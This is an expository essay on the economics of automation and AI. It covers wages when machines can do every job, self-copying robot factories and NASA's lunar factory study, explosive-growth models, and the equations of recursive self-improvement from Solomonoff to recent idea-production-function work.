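Nilsson argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI could also do the new jobs that, according to the usual reassurance, technology would create. If an automated economy needs more programmers, repairers or advisers, and machines can program, repair and advise, then employers will fill the new posts with machines. Leontief's horses were in the same position, because the motor industry created many jobs but horses could do none of them.

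Nilsson thought most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, so they ought to welcome machines that removed the need for toil. The economic obstacle was that most people also got their income from those jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had said much the same in 1964, but it had assumed that machines were already close to doing everything. Nilsson gave a reason why new jobs would not solve the problem once machines could do everything.

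His argument is about what machines will be able to do, and it needs a further step to reach a conclusion about pay. A machine that can do a new job may still cost more than a person. Simon's equation can supply the missing step. In every row of the earlier table, a unit of output took at least some human labour. Nilsson's machines add a method that takes none, so its whole cost is capital:

(1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1

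If this method needs 0.6 of capital for each unit, anyone who invests in it earns 67%. More saving no longer lowers the return, because the number of workers doesn't limit how many workerless factories the owners can build. No one will lend to an ordinary employer for less than 67%, and at that rate the employer can pay workers only 0.67. This wage is now permanent, whereas before it lasted only for the two years it took to build enough capital.

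The next table shows how the long-run wage depends on the cost of a workerless method. It assumes that producers can still use either of Simon's methods, that savers will accept a 10% return if they can't get more, and that land and materials never run short.

| Capital per unit without workers | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 or more | 10% | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.67 |
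| 0.5 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 150% | 0 |

So machines that can do everything need not hurt workers. While the machines are expensive, nobody uses them and the wage stays at 1.80. Somewhat cheaper machines reduce the wage to 1.50, which is still above the original 1.12. Workers are worse off than before any automation only when the machines are cheaper still. In the last row, the workerless method takes no more capital than the original method did with workers, so hiring people saves no capital.

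Nilsson also asked whether payments to the owners of robots should count as wages or as interest. The answer affects any claim about "labour". In the farming country of 100 people, 100 tractors and 300 robots, the harvest was 2,000 tonnes. If robots count as labour, labour receives 1,000 tonnes, or half the harvest, which is the same share as before the robots came. If robots count as capital, labour receives only the 250 tonnes that go to people, or an eighth. Everyone's income is the same either way. An economist could therefore say truthfully that labour had kept its share, even though the human farm workers had lost half their pay.

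People's income then depends largely on who owns the robots. James Albus had already proposed a plan to give everybody a stake in them.

### Simon's result made exact

Simon's equation had little influence on economists. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, rediscovered his central result without knowing of his book. They allowed for many goods and several kinds of worker, and concluded that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. New technology will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

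The logic is the same as in Simon's one-good economy. Producers switch to a new method only if it is cheaper at current wages and prices, and competition then forces them to pass the saving on to somebody. If the return on capital hasn't changed and machines haven't become more expensive, the gain must go to workers. Because this result holds only for workers on average, particular groups can still lose, as the cotton weavers did.

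The condition on prices is necessary because a costly machine has the same effect as a high interest rate. If a unit of capital in Simon's automated method cost 1.5 consumer goods instead of 1, with interest still at 10%, capital would take 0.825 of each unit of output and the wage would drop to 0.70, well below the original 1.12. If the price instead fell to 0.8, the wage would rise to 2.24. Caselli and Manning report that investment goods have been getting cheaper, which favours workers.

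But cheap machines help workers only while producers still need people to work alongside them. A production method that needs no workers and yields 67% violates the theorem's assumption of a constant return on capital, however cheap machines become. So the theorem makes Simon's claim precise for ordinary automation, but it doesn't cover Nilsson's machines, which violate that assumption.

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In Simon's example, automation cuts labour's share of output from 56% to 45% but raises the wage by 61%. Labour's share has been falling in the United States, and many people take this as a sign that workers are losing out. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, study the general relationship between the share and the wage. The wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so a lower share reduces the wage directly, but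 the technology that lowers the share may also raise output. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the share at which the wage is highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

They then estimate that labour's share is above this level in all twelve industrial countries they examine, including Austria and the United States, so more automation should raise average wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in labour's share is associated with a 2.4% rise in the wage, and they attribute about 16% of wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They add that the result would not hold if the share were falling because firms had gained market power.

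The estimates are much less secure than the theorem, because they depend on the unit in which economists measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, output per hour equals capital per hour raised to the power of capital's share. Suppose each hour of work uses $250 of capital, and capital's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If economists measure capital in dollars, output rises from 9.1 to 15.8 and the wage rises from 5.5 to 7.9. If they measure it in thousands of dollars, capital is 0.25, output falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the wage falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The unit should not determine whether automation helps workers. Answering that question requires knowing how much a particular technology raises output, which the formula does not provide.

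### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the path to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into small tasks of differing complexity and assume that technology automates ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which makes labour more abundant relative to the tasks left for it, and capital accumulation, which makes labour scarcer again.

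If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people may always have work that machines cannot yet do, and wages can rise forever. Simon's optimism depends on this case. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. According to Korinek and Suh, wages may also fall well before that point if automation outpaces investment. Simon's 100 workers experienced a mild version of this during the two years they waited for enough capital. If new methods kept arriving, the wait might not end before machines could do everything.

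Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens after that. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace a person in any kind of work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and producing food are probably bottlenecks. Other tasks, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, are supplementary, which means growth can continue without them.

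Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not leave any of the bottleneck tasks to people alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that machines did the accounts and people settled the complaints, and that the economy needed both to grow. If the number of machines kept increasing but the number of people didn't, there would soon be far more accounts than anyone needed and a severe shortage of people to settle complaints, so it would be worth moving some machines to complaints. People could still settle complaints alongside them, but the cost of a machine would then set their pay.

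In the long run, a person's wage equals the value of the computing it would take to replace them, or less if they do supplementary work that has not been automated. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing to replace a worker, and each unit can produce $3 worth of output an hour. The wage is then $30 an hour. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of computing, total output is $6,000 an hour, and workers receive half. With 99,000 units, output is $300,000 an hour and workers receive 1%, but their wage is still $30. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income goes to zero while wages remain positive and are higher on average than before artificial general intelligence.

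This is much more cheerful than a collapse, partly because human labour in Restrepo's model can produce output without land, buildings or tools. People could therefore ignore the machines and trade only among themselves, so a competitive market can't push their average pay below what human labour alone can produce. Korinek and Suh note that scarce inputs that can't be reproduced may make wages fall further. If demand from machines raises the price of land and energy, people who own neither may be unable to produce on their own what they produced before. Horses were in that position. They could pull a plough as well as ever, but farmers owned the land that grew their oats and had a better use for it.

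## Factories that build copies of themselves

Nilsson's machines could do any job, including those in a robot factory, which matter most for growth. Labour becomes an accumulable input only if robots can build robots, because otherwise the number of people limits how fast the robot workforce can grow. The farming country avoided this problem because its owners got each robot by giving up 50 tonnes of grain. From the mid-twentieth century, a few mathematicians and engineers asked whether machines could build their own successors without human help, and how quickly.

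### Von Neumann's automata and growth model

One old argument held that a machine could never copy itself, because it would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. According to Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine follows the instructions to find the right parts and join them into a duplicate with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine only copies it. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof for a more abstract world, a checkerboard on which each square can be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible but doesn't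 address its cost. The machine in the sea gets its parts free and ready-made, whereas a factory would have to make them.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) credits von Neumann with separate work in economics, a way to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it produces all its own inputs. Suppose robots last one year. Making a robot takes a quarter of a robot's yearly work and half a tonne of steel, while making a tonne of steel takes an eighth of a robot's yearly work and a quarter of a tonne of steel. An economy with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel can then make 200 robots and 400 tonnes of steel by the end of the year. It can keep doubling every year, which is the fastest growth any plan can sustain. If it used all 100 robots to make robots, it would have 400 of them after a year but no steel, and production would stop.

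### Moravec's machine societies

Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University's AI laboratory, thought such an economy would do best in space. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, described "self-reproducing robot factories" in the asteroids. Solar-powered machines would mine raw materials, automatic plants would turn them into metals, plastics and semiconductors, and robots would make these into more robots and plants. He wrote that the system would grow exponentially if the machines reproduced faster than they wore out.

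Suppose each robot yields output worth half its own cost every year, the owners reinvest half of that output, and 10% of the robots wear out. Then

growth rate = share reinvested × yield per robot − share worn out = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 15%

At this rate the stock of robots doubles in about five years, and 100 robots become about 108,000 in fifty years. If the owners reinvested only a fifth of the output, the new robots would replace the old ones and the stock would not grow. If they reinvested all of it, the stock would grow by 40% a year and double in about two years.

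Moravec also argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978) that a society of machines would double much faster than one that had to build human habitats. People in space need air, pressure, gravity and shielding, while machines can operate in open sunlight. He pointed out elsewhere that the Apollo programme spent $40 billion putting people on the Moon, while the Viking programme landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. In his view, the human part of a mixed community would become "a parasitic drag", and communities with more machines per person would outgrow the others and eventually account for most of the intelligent activity in the solar system.

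Small differences in growth add up in this way. Suppose a community of machines and a mixed community of machines and people start out equal in size. The machine community reinvests half its output and grows by 15% a year. The mixed one spends a tenth of its output on housing people, so it reinvests 40% and grows by 10%. After a century, the mixed community has grown almost 14,000-fold, but the machine community is 85 times as large as the mixed one.

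But this assumes that the cost of supporting people grows with the economy. Suppose instead that the population and its needs stay the same. A community that starts with 100 robots and spends the equivalent of five robots a year on its people also grows by 10% at first. As it gets richer, that expense becomes negligible and its growth rate rises towards 15%. In the long run, it has two thirds as many robots as the machine community. Moravec expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero. In that case, too, people would barely slow growth, unless each person consumed ever more or people insisted on supervising work that machines could do faster alone. The two-thirds figure also assumes that there are enough asteroids for both communities. If the faster one claims the best sites first, the slower one may have nowhere to expand.

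Moravec did not want people to be left behind, and suggested that they might keep up by moving their minds into computers.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team in a NASA study in Santa Clara, California, tried to design a self-copying factory for the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the study's report. In the more detailed of the team's two designs, a spacecraft lands a 100-tonne "seed", and robots unpack it onto a paved disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. One section of the factory extracts chemical elements from lunar soil, another makes them into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. The factory can then make useful products, more of itself, or a second seed.

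The team assumed that the seed would weigh 100 tonnes and take a year to copy itself. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the chemical equipment could not shrink much further. It then estimated that a seed able to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes, a range that includes the assumed mass, and would need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The team called its numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

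In its growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. Setup takes the first working year.

| Working years | Calendar years | Yearly output if each factory copies itself alone (tonnes) | Yearly output if all factories build each copy together (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
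| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

When the factories cooperate, they finish each copy sooner and it starts helping at once, so the number of factories grows by a factor of about 2.7 per working year instead of doubling. The study's most striking claim, that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years, assumes cooperation and counts in working years. With simple doubling, output after ten calendar years is 1,600 tonnes a year. (A formula printed with the table, P = 100 log₂ N, must be a slip, since it gives 512 factories a yearly output of only 900 tonnes, while the table gives them 51,200.) About three billion seeds would cover the whole Moon, and simple doubling would produce that many in roughly 65 calendar years.

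### Closure

All of this depends on what the team called closure, the share of its own parts and materials that the factory can supply. The factory also needs sources of energy and control. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was attainable for particular products. The remaining 4–10% would be "vitamin parts" sent from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

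Full closure is difficult because every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that make them add 500 more kinds, the machines that make those add another 250, and so on. The list ends at 2,000 kinds. If each kind of part required more than one new kind on average, the list would never end. The team was confident that it does end, because the world's industry already makes all the machines it uses. But that industry is enormous and has human workers, and the team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

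The team did calculate closure for raw materials. Its design used 18 chemical elements, and getting enough of each would require processing 45 tonnes of lunar soil for every tonne of factory. A factory that used the 84 elements of American industry, in the same proportions, would need almost 3,000 tonnes. In either case, 2 to 14 tonnes would be enough for more than 90% closure, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10%. These figures cover only the supply of elements, so they don't show whether a 100-tonne factory could make computer chips from the plentiful silicon in lunar soil.

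A factory on Earth with human staff avoids much of this difficulty. *Replicating systems concepts*, the study's chapter on these factories, left open whether full self-copying would ever be economical on Earth. According to its *Applications* section, the main advantage of removing people altogether was that factories could be placed where no workers lived.

### An input that robots cannot copy

Vitamin parts, which a factory cannot copy, can soon limit growth even when they make up little of its mass. At 95% closure, every new 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes from Earth, so rockets that deliver 50 tonnes each working year can supply ten new factories. If each factory builds one copy per working year, this limit has no effect while there are fewer than ten factories. Once there are 500, ten more is growth of only 2%. Raising closure to 99% would let the same rockets supply fifty factories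 a year, but factories that double every working year would outgrow that fivefold increase in little more than two years.

The vitamin parts are an extreme case because no amount of lunar labour can replace a missing chip, whereas producers can usually economise on a scarce input. If the robots in the earlier example also need land, and land has an exponent of one tenth in the production function, each robot produces less as the land gets more crowded.

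| Robots, compared with the start | Yearly yield per robot, as a share of its cost | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 9,500 | 0.20 | 0% |

Without land, the stock would grow a thousandfold in about 49 years. With land, it takes about 110 years, and growth eventually stops because all the new robots go to replace old ones. Better technology could keep growth going by raising the yield. Because land has a weight of only a tenth, the first few doublings hardly differ from the case without it, so early growth is little help in predicting where growth will end.

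### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus put the argument into a standard growth model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). The model has a fixed amount of labour and an input that can be accumulated and keeps improving, which he calls "information capital". The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch to an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, producers spend a shrinking share of their money on the cheaper input, and the scarcity of workers eventually limits growth. If it is above one, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and output becomes nearly proportional to capital, as in the robot example.

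Because Nordhaus's capital also improves, growth then accelerates without limit. If the yield per robot in the earlier example rose by 10% a year, the growth rate would rise from 15% to about 55% in ten years. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, the elasticity is 1.25, and growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages rise enormously too, because capital with an elasticity of 1.25, unlike the farming country's robots, never fully replaces workers. Nordhaus also used the model to argue against Simon, who had expected productivity to keep rising at about the same pace. If computers could do everything, as Simon had predicted, Nordhaus thought productivity would probably accelerate greatly.

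He then looked for six signs of such an acceleration in American data, most of which ran to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates part of the exercise every month, and its *Tracking the economic singularity* gives readings for July 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
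| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising faster than output | No | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. He extended the two positive trends in a straight line and concluded that a singularity was at least a century away. But straight-line extrapolation is unreliable here because, in his own model, the process starts slowly and then speeds up.

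The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the fourth sign because a self-copying economy would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio of capital to output. It added other measures, bringing the total to twelve. In July 2026, two of them gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". One of the new measures is close to an economic version of closure. It traces each dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain to find how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share were 100%, machines could make the product, and everything that goes into it, without human labour. For electronics, capital's share is flat or falling slightly.

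The lab deliberately chose measures of what has already happened in the economy. These measures can show that robots are not yet building an industrial base, but they can't show how fast such a base would grow.

### How fast a robot-built industry could double

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things, with physical labour perhaps doubling in days. They put the gain from the first stage at about tenfold, from more productive workers (2×), better-run organisations (3×) and more people in manual work (2×). They expect that once robots do all the physical work, the robots and their factories will copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

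Binder combined von Neumann's growth calculation with Leontief's input-output tables, using American data for 402 industries in 2017. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work but that production methods stayed the same. He found that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of the investment, most of which would go on the factories, machinery and power supply that the robots need. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

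NASA's factory also copied itself in one year, but the team had assumed that figure, so it doesn't support the later estimates. The robot example doubles much more slowly because of its assumptions about yield and saving. Doubling every year would require each robot to yield 1.1 times its own cost, with all of it reinvested. Like Moravec, Binder expects high reinvestment because countries and companies that consume more of their output will fall behind. Governments could slow the process, though Binder doubts that all of them would.

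Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But if output doubled every year, that would leave only a little over four years to automate the last task.

Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Paying ten times as much for ore would take only about another 9% of output. But mining's small share today doesn't show that miners could double production every year. If they couldn't, the price of ore would keep rising until that share was no longer small. Binder also acknowledges that the main estimate ignores the depletion of the best deposits.

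Energy is a larger expense. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy is several times larger, while climate damage would limit the use of coal and gas. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Nordhaus was more optimistic about physical limits in general, noting that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. But computers started extremely far from any physical limit, and the energy needed to smelt metal cannot fall by a comparable factor.

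Building time matters more the faster the economy grows. In the robot example, if new robots took two more years to come into service, growth would fall from 15% to about 10.5% and the doubling time would rise from five years to seven. In an economy that had been doubling every year, the same delay would raise the doubling time to 1.9 years. A three-year building project in an economy that doubles every year has to be sized for an economy eight times larger than the one in which work begins. Binder still gets a doubling time well below two years when realistic construction times are included.

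These rates apply to an industrial base that robots already run. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that even if AI became capable enough overnight, human workers in existing factories would have to build the first robots. In Binder's simulation of this transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

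## The first equations for machines that improve themselves

A factory that copies itself makes more machines, but not better ones. Good had argued that machines would improve their own designs, but he gave no formula for how fast. Ray Solomonoff supplied one twenty years later. He was a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning and had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where modern AI research began. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he forecast a series of milestones and calculated when progress would become infinite under his equations.

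### Solomonoff's infinity point

The Dartmouth workshop was milestone A. The rest were still to come.

| Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|
| B. A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D. A machine that can read and use almost any English text | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
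| E. A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F. Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G. Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means ten, milestone G falls between 2022 and 2076. Nearly all of that spread comes from milestone B. The final 11 years come from a calculation with strong assumptions, so that figure is less precise than it looks.

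Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the cost halved every four years. At that rate, the cost of ten thousand such machines, enough to match the people who advance computer science, would fall from $100 billion in 1985 to about $100 million in 2025. His calculation starts at that point, with a budget of $10 million a year.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly budget as a share of the starting price of a whole artificial community, so here it is 0.1. Writing dc/dt for the yearly increase in c, Solomonoff's two equations are

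dc/dt = R × x

dx/dt = a × c × x

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves by a percentage proportional to the size of the community. The original community doubles computing power per dollar every four years, so the constant *a* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives c × dc = (R/a) × dx. Adding up both sides from the starting values gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/a) × (x − 1). Solving this for R × x and substituting it into the first equation leaves

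dc/dt = R + a × (c² − 1)/2

The c² term makes c reach infinity in a finite time. When c is large, doubling the community quadruples its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

| Years | Community | Community if people alone improved computers |
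|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| 11 | Infinite | 4.3 |

Solomonoff gave 11.11 years for this budget, but his equation gives 11.0. His figures for larger and smaller budgets are also about a tenth of a year too high. The correct figures are 4.5 years for $100 million a year and 21.4 years for $1 million a year, so spending a hundred times as much cuts the time to the infinity point by a factor of less than five.

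He knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped applying, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But in his equations the community takes 9.8 years to grow tenfold and just one more year to reach a hundredfold. By then a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, which would take 52 years at the old rate. So even the hundredfold claim depends on the period just before the infinity, where the equations are least reliable. The equations also leave no time for designing and building each new kind of chip.

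### Vinge's singularity and Moravec's equations

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name "singularity" for such a point. In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected progress to be much faster afterwards, and compared the change to the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining the results of their actions. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would bring a similar jump.

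Moravec turned this into mathematics. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and assumed that

V = e^W

Every addition to knowledge therefore multiplies speed by the same factor. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better chip design doubles the speed, the two together give a fourfold gain.

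If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power. If computers do all the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = e^W. Rearranging gives e^(−W) dW = dt, and integrating both sides gives −e^(−W) = t, or V = −1/t. Time here runs from negative values up to zero. Speed is 1 at time −1, 10 at −0.1 and 100 at −0.01, and becomes infinite at zero.

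Moravec thought it most realistic to count both people and computers, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −0.69. When people worked alone, computing power doubled every 0.69 time units. The singularity, at t = 0, therefore comes exactly one of those doubling times after computers match people's contribution, which is four years at Solomonoff's rate.

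Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But he found that a much weaker assumption still produces a singularity. If V = W², the equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + W², whose solution, W = tan t, reaches infinity at t = π/2. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, so that V = W, growth is exponential, with no singularity.

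In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish. Another participant thought the more serious problem was that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### The idea production function

One product of that research was a formula that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995, and which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. It is an idea production function:

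rate of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as technology advances, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

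Solomonoff's second equation is this formula with both exponents equal to 1. Moravec's V = e^W is equivalent, since it gives dV/dt = V × V when computers do all the research. Neither equation accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as they have historically. According to Cunningham and colleagues, φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Sustaining Moore's law therefore took a growing number of researchers, whereas Moravec's first case assumed a constant number.

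That does not rule out an explosion. Suppose the technology itself supplies the research effort, so that effort equals the technology level A. Then

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ + φ)

Let the constant be 0.1 and the starting level 1. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, the exponents add to 0.8. Dividing both sides by A^0.8 and adding up over time gives

A^0.2 = 1 + 0.02t, so A = (1 + 0.02t)^5

which grows forever but ever more slowly in percentage terms. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the exponents add to 1.1, and the same steps give

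A^(−0.1) = 1 − 0.01t, so A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)^10

After 100 years the denominator reaches zero and A becomes infinite. This is called a finite-time blow-up, and the model must fail before it happens.

| Years | People do the research (φ = 0.5) | Machines do it (0.6 + 0.2) | Machines do it (0.6 + 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 12 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 75 | 23 | 98 | 1 million |
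| 90 | 30 | 172 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 36 | 243 | Infinite |

All three columns start with growth of 10% a year. In the column where people do the research, the number of researchers stays constant. The two machine columns are still similar after ten years, so it would be hard to tell from early data which one the world was following.

Growth blows up whenever λ + φ exceeds 1, is exponential if the sum is exactly 1, and slows if it is lower. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same threshold. He showed that an exponent of (n + 1)/n leads to a singularity at time n, however slightly the exponent exceeds 1. With the constant set at 1, an exponent of 1.1 leads to a singularity at time 10. With the smaller constant in the table, the singularity takes ten times as long to arrive.

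Good did not say how fast improvements get harder to find. Under the formula, an intelligence explosion requires φ to be greater than 1 − λ. In a reply to Good, Cunningham and colleagues add that bottlenecks could also prevent an explosion, even after machines can do all the research.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on whose progress counts

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky looked to human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs for evidence about returns on cognitive reinvestment. He thought human evolution counted against steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection had turned an ape's mind into a human one in a few million years, with a brain only a few times as large.

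The evolutionary record provides some evidence about φ but little about λ. It suggests that improvements in brains did not quickly become harder to find. But better brains did not make natural selection more effective at designing brains, so the effort going into brain design did not grow with the results. The record therefore contains no example of the feedback that Good had in mind.

Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, doubted that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He expected AI to advance through many modest innovations from many sources. If a project does 1% of the research it relies on, doubling its ability raises the total effort by only 1%, and most of the feedback depends on other people's work. Yudkowsky thought a project could improve its own AI without much outside help, in which case the feedback stays inside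 the project.

Hanson's objection concerns who would benefit from an explosion more than whether one would occur. If λ + φ exceeds 1 for the world as a whole, progress still accelerates, but many competitors share the benefits.

### Tasks and experiments that hold research back

The worked examples assume that machines can supply every kind of research effort. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2017 what happens if machines can do only some tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains why they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. When tasks are complements, rapid progress on some can't sustain overall growth, because the lagging tasks take up a growing share of the cost.

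Tadepalli calculates the most research that a fixed number of people can support when AI does unlimited amounts of everything else:

maximum effort = people's effort × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same measure that Nordhaus used for labour and capital. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. If no task can make up for another, σ is 0 and research can rise at most tenfold. If σ is 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main estimate, research can rise at most about 370-fold. Automating more tasks raises the limit, so Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink fast enough, but does not require full automation at any particular date.

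AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took the other 10%. Suppose research effort depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and on computing for experiments with an exponent of 0.45. If AI supplies the labour but the stock of computers stays the same, effort grows only as A^0.55. In the example where technology became infinite after 100 years, this reduces λ from 0.6 to 0.33. The exponents then add to 0.83, and technology after 100 years is about 345 times its starting level.

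That result depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated this using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, which would let AI researchers make up for the shortage of computing by thinking harder about fewer experiments. But they find that computing may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest current models.

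Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs that help only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers who can run only small experiments might never notice the value of such an idea.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Nobody has to measure λ and φ separately to find out which side of the threshold AI is on. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the idea production function implies that

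growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

The right-hand side exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. It is 0.75 in the first worked case and 1.2 in the second. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this ratio to a "software" explosion, in which AI improves its own programs without new chips. When the ratio is above 1, doubling cumulative research more than doubles software quality, which is more than enough to produce the next doubling of research.

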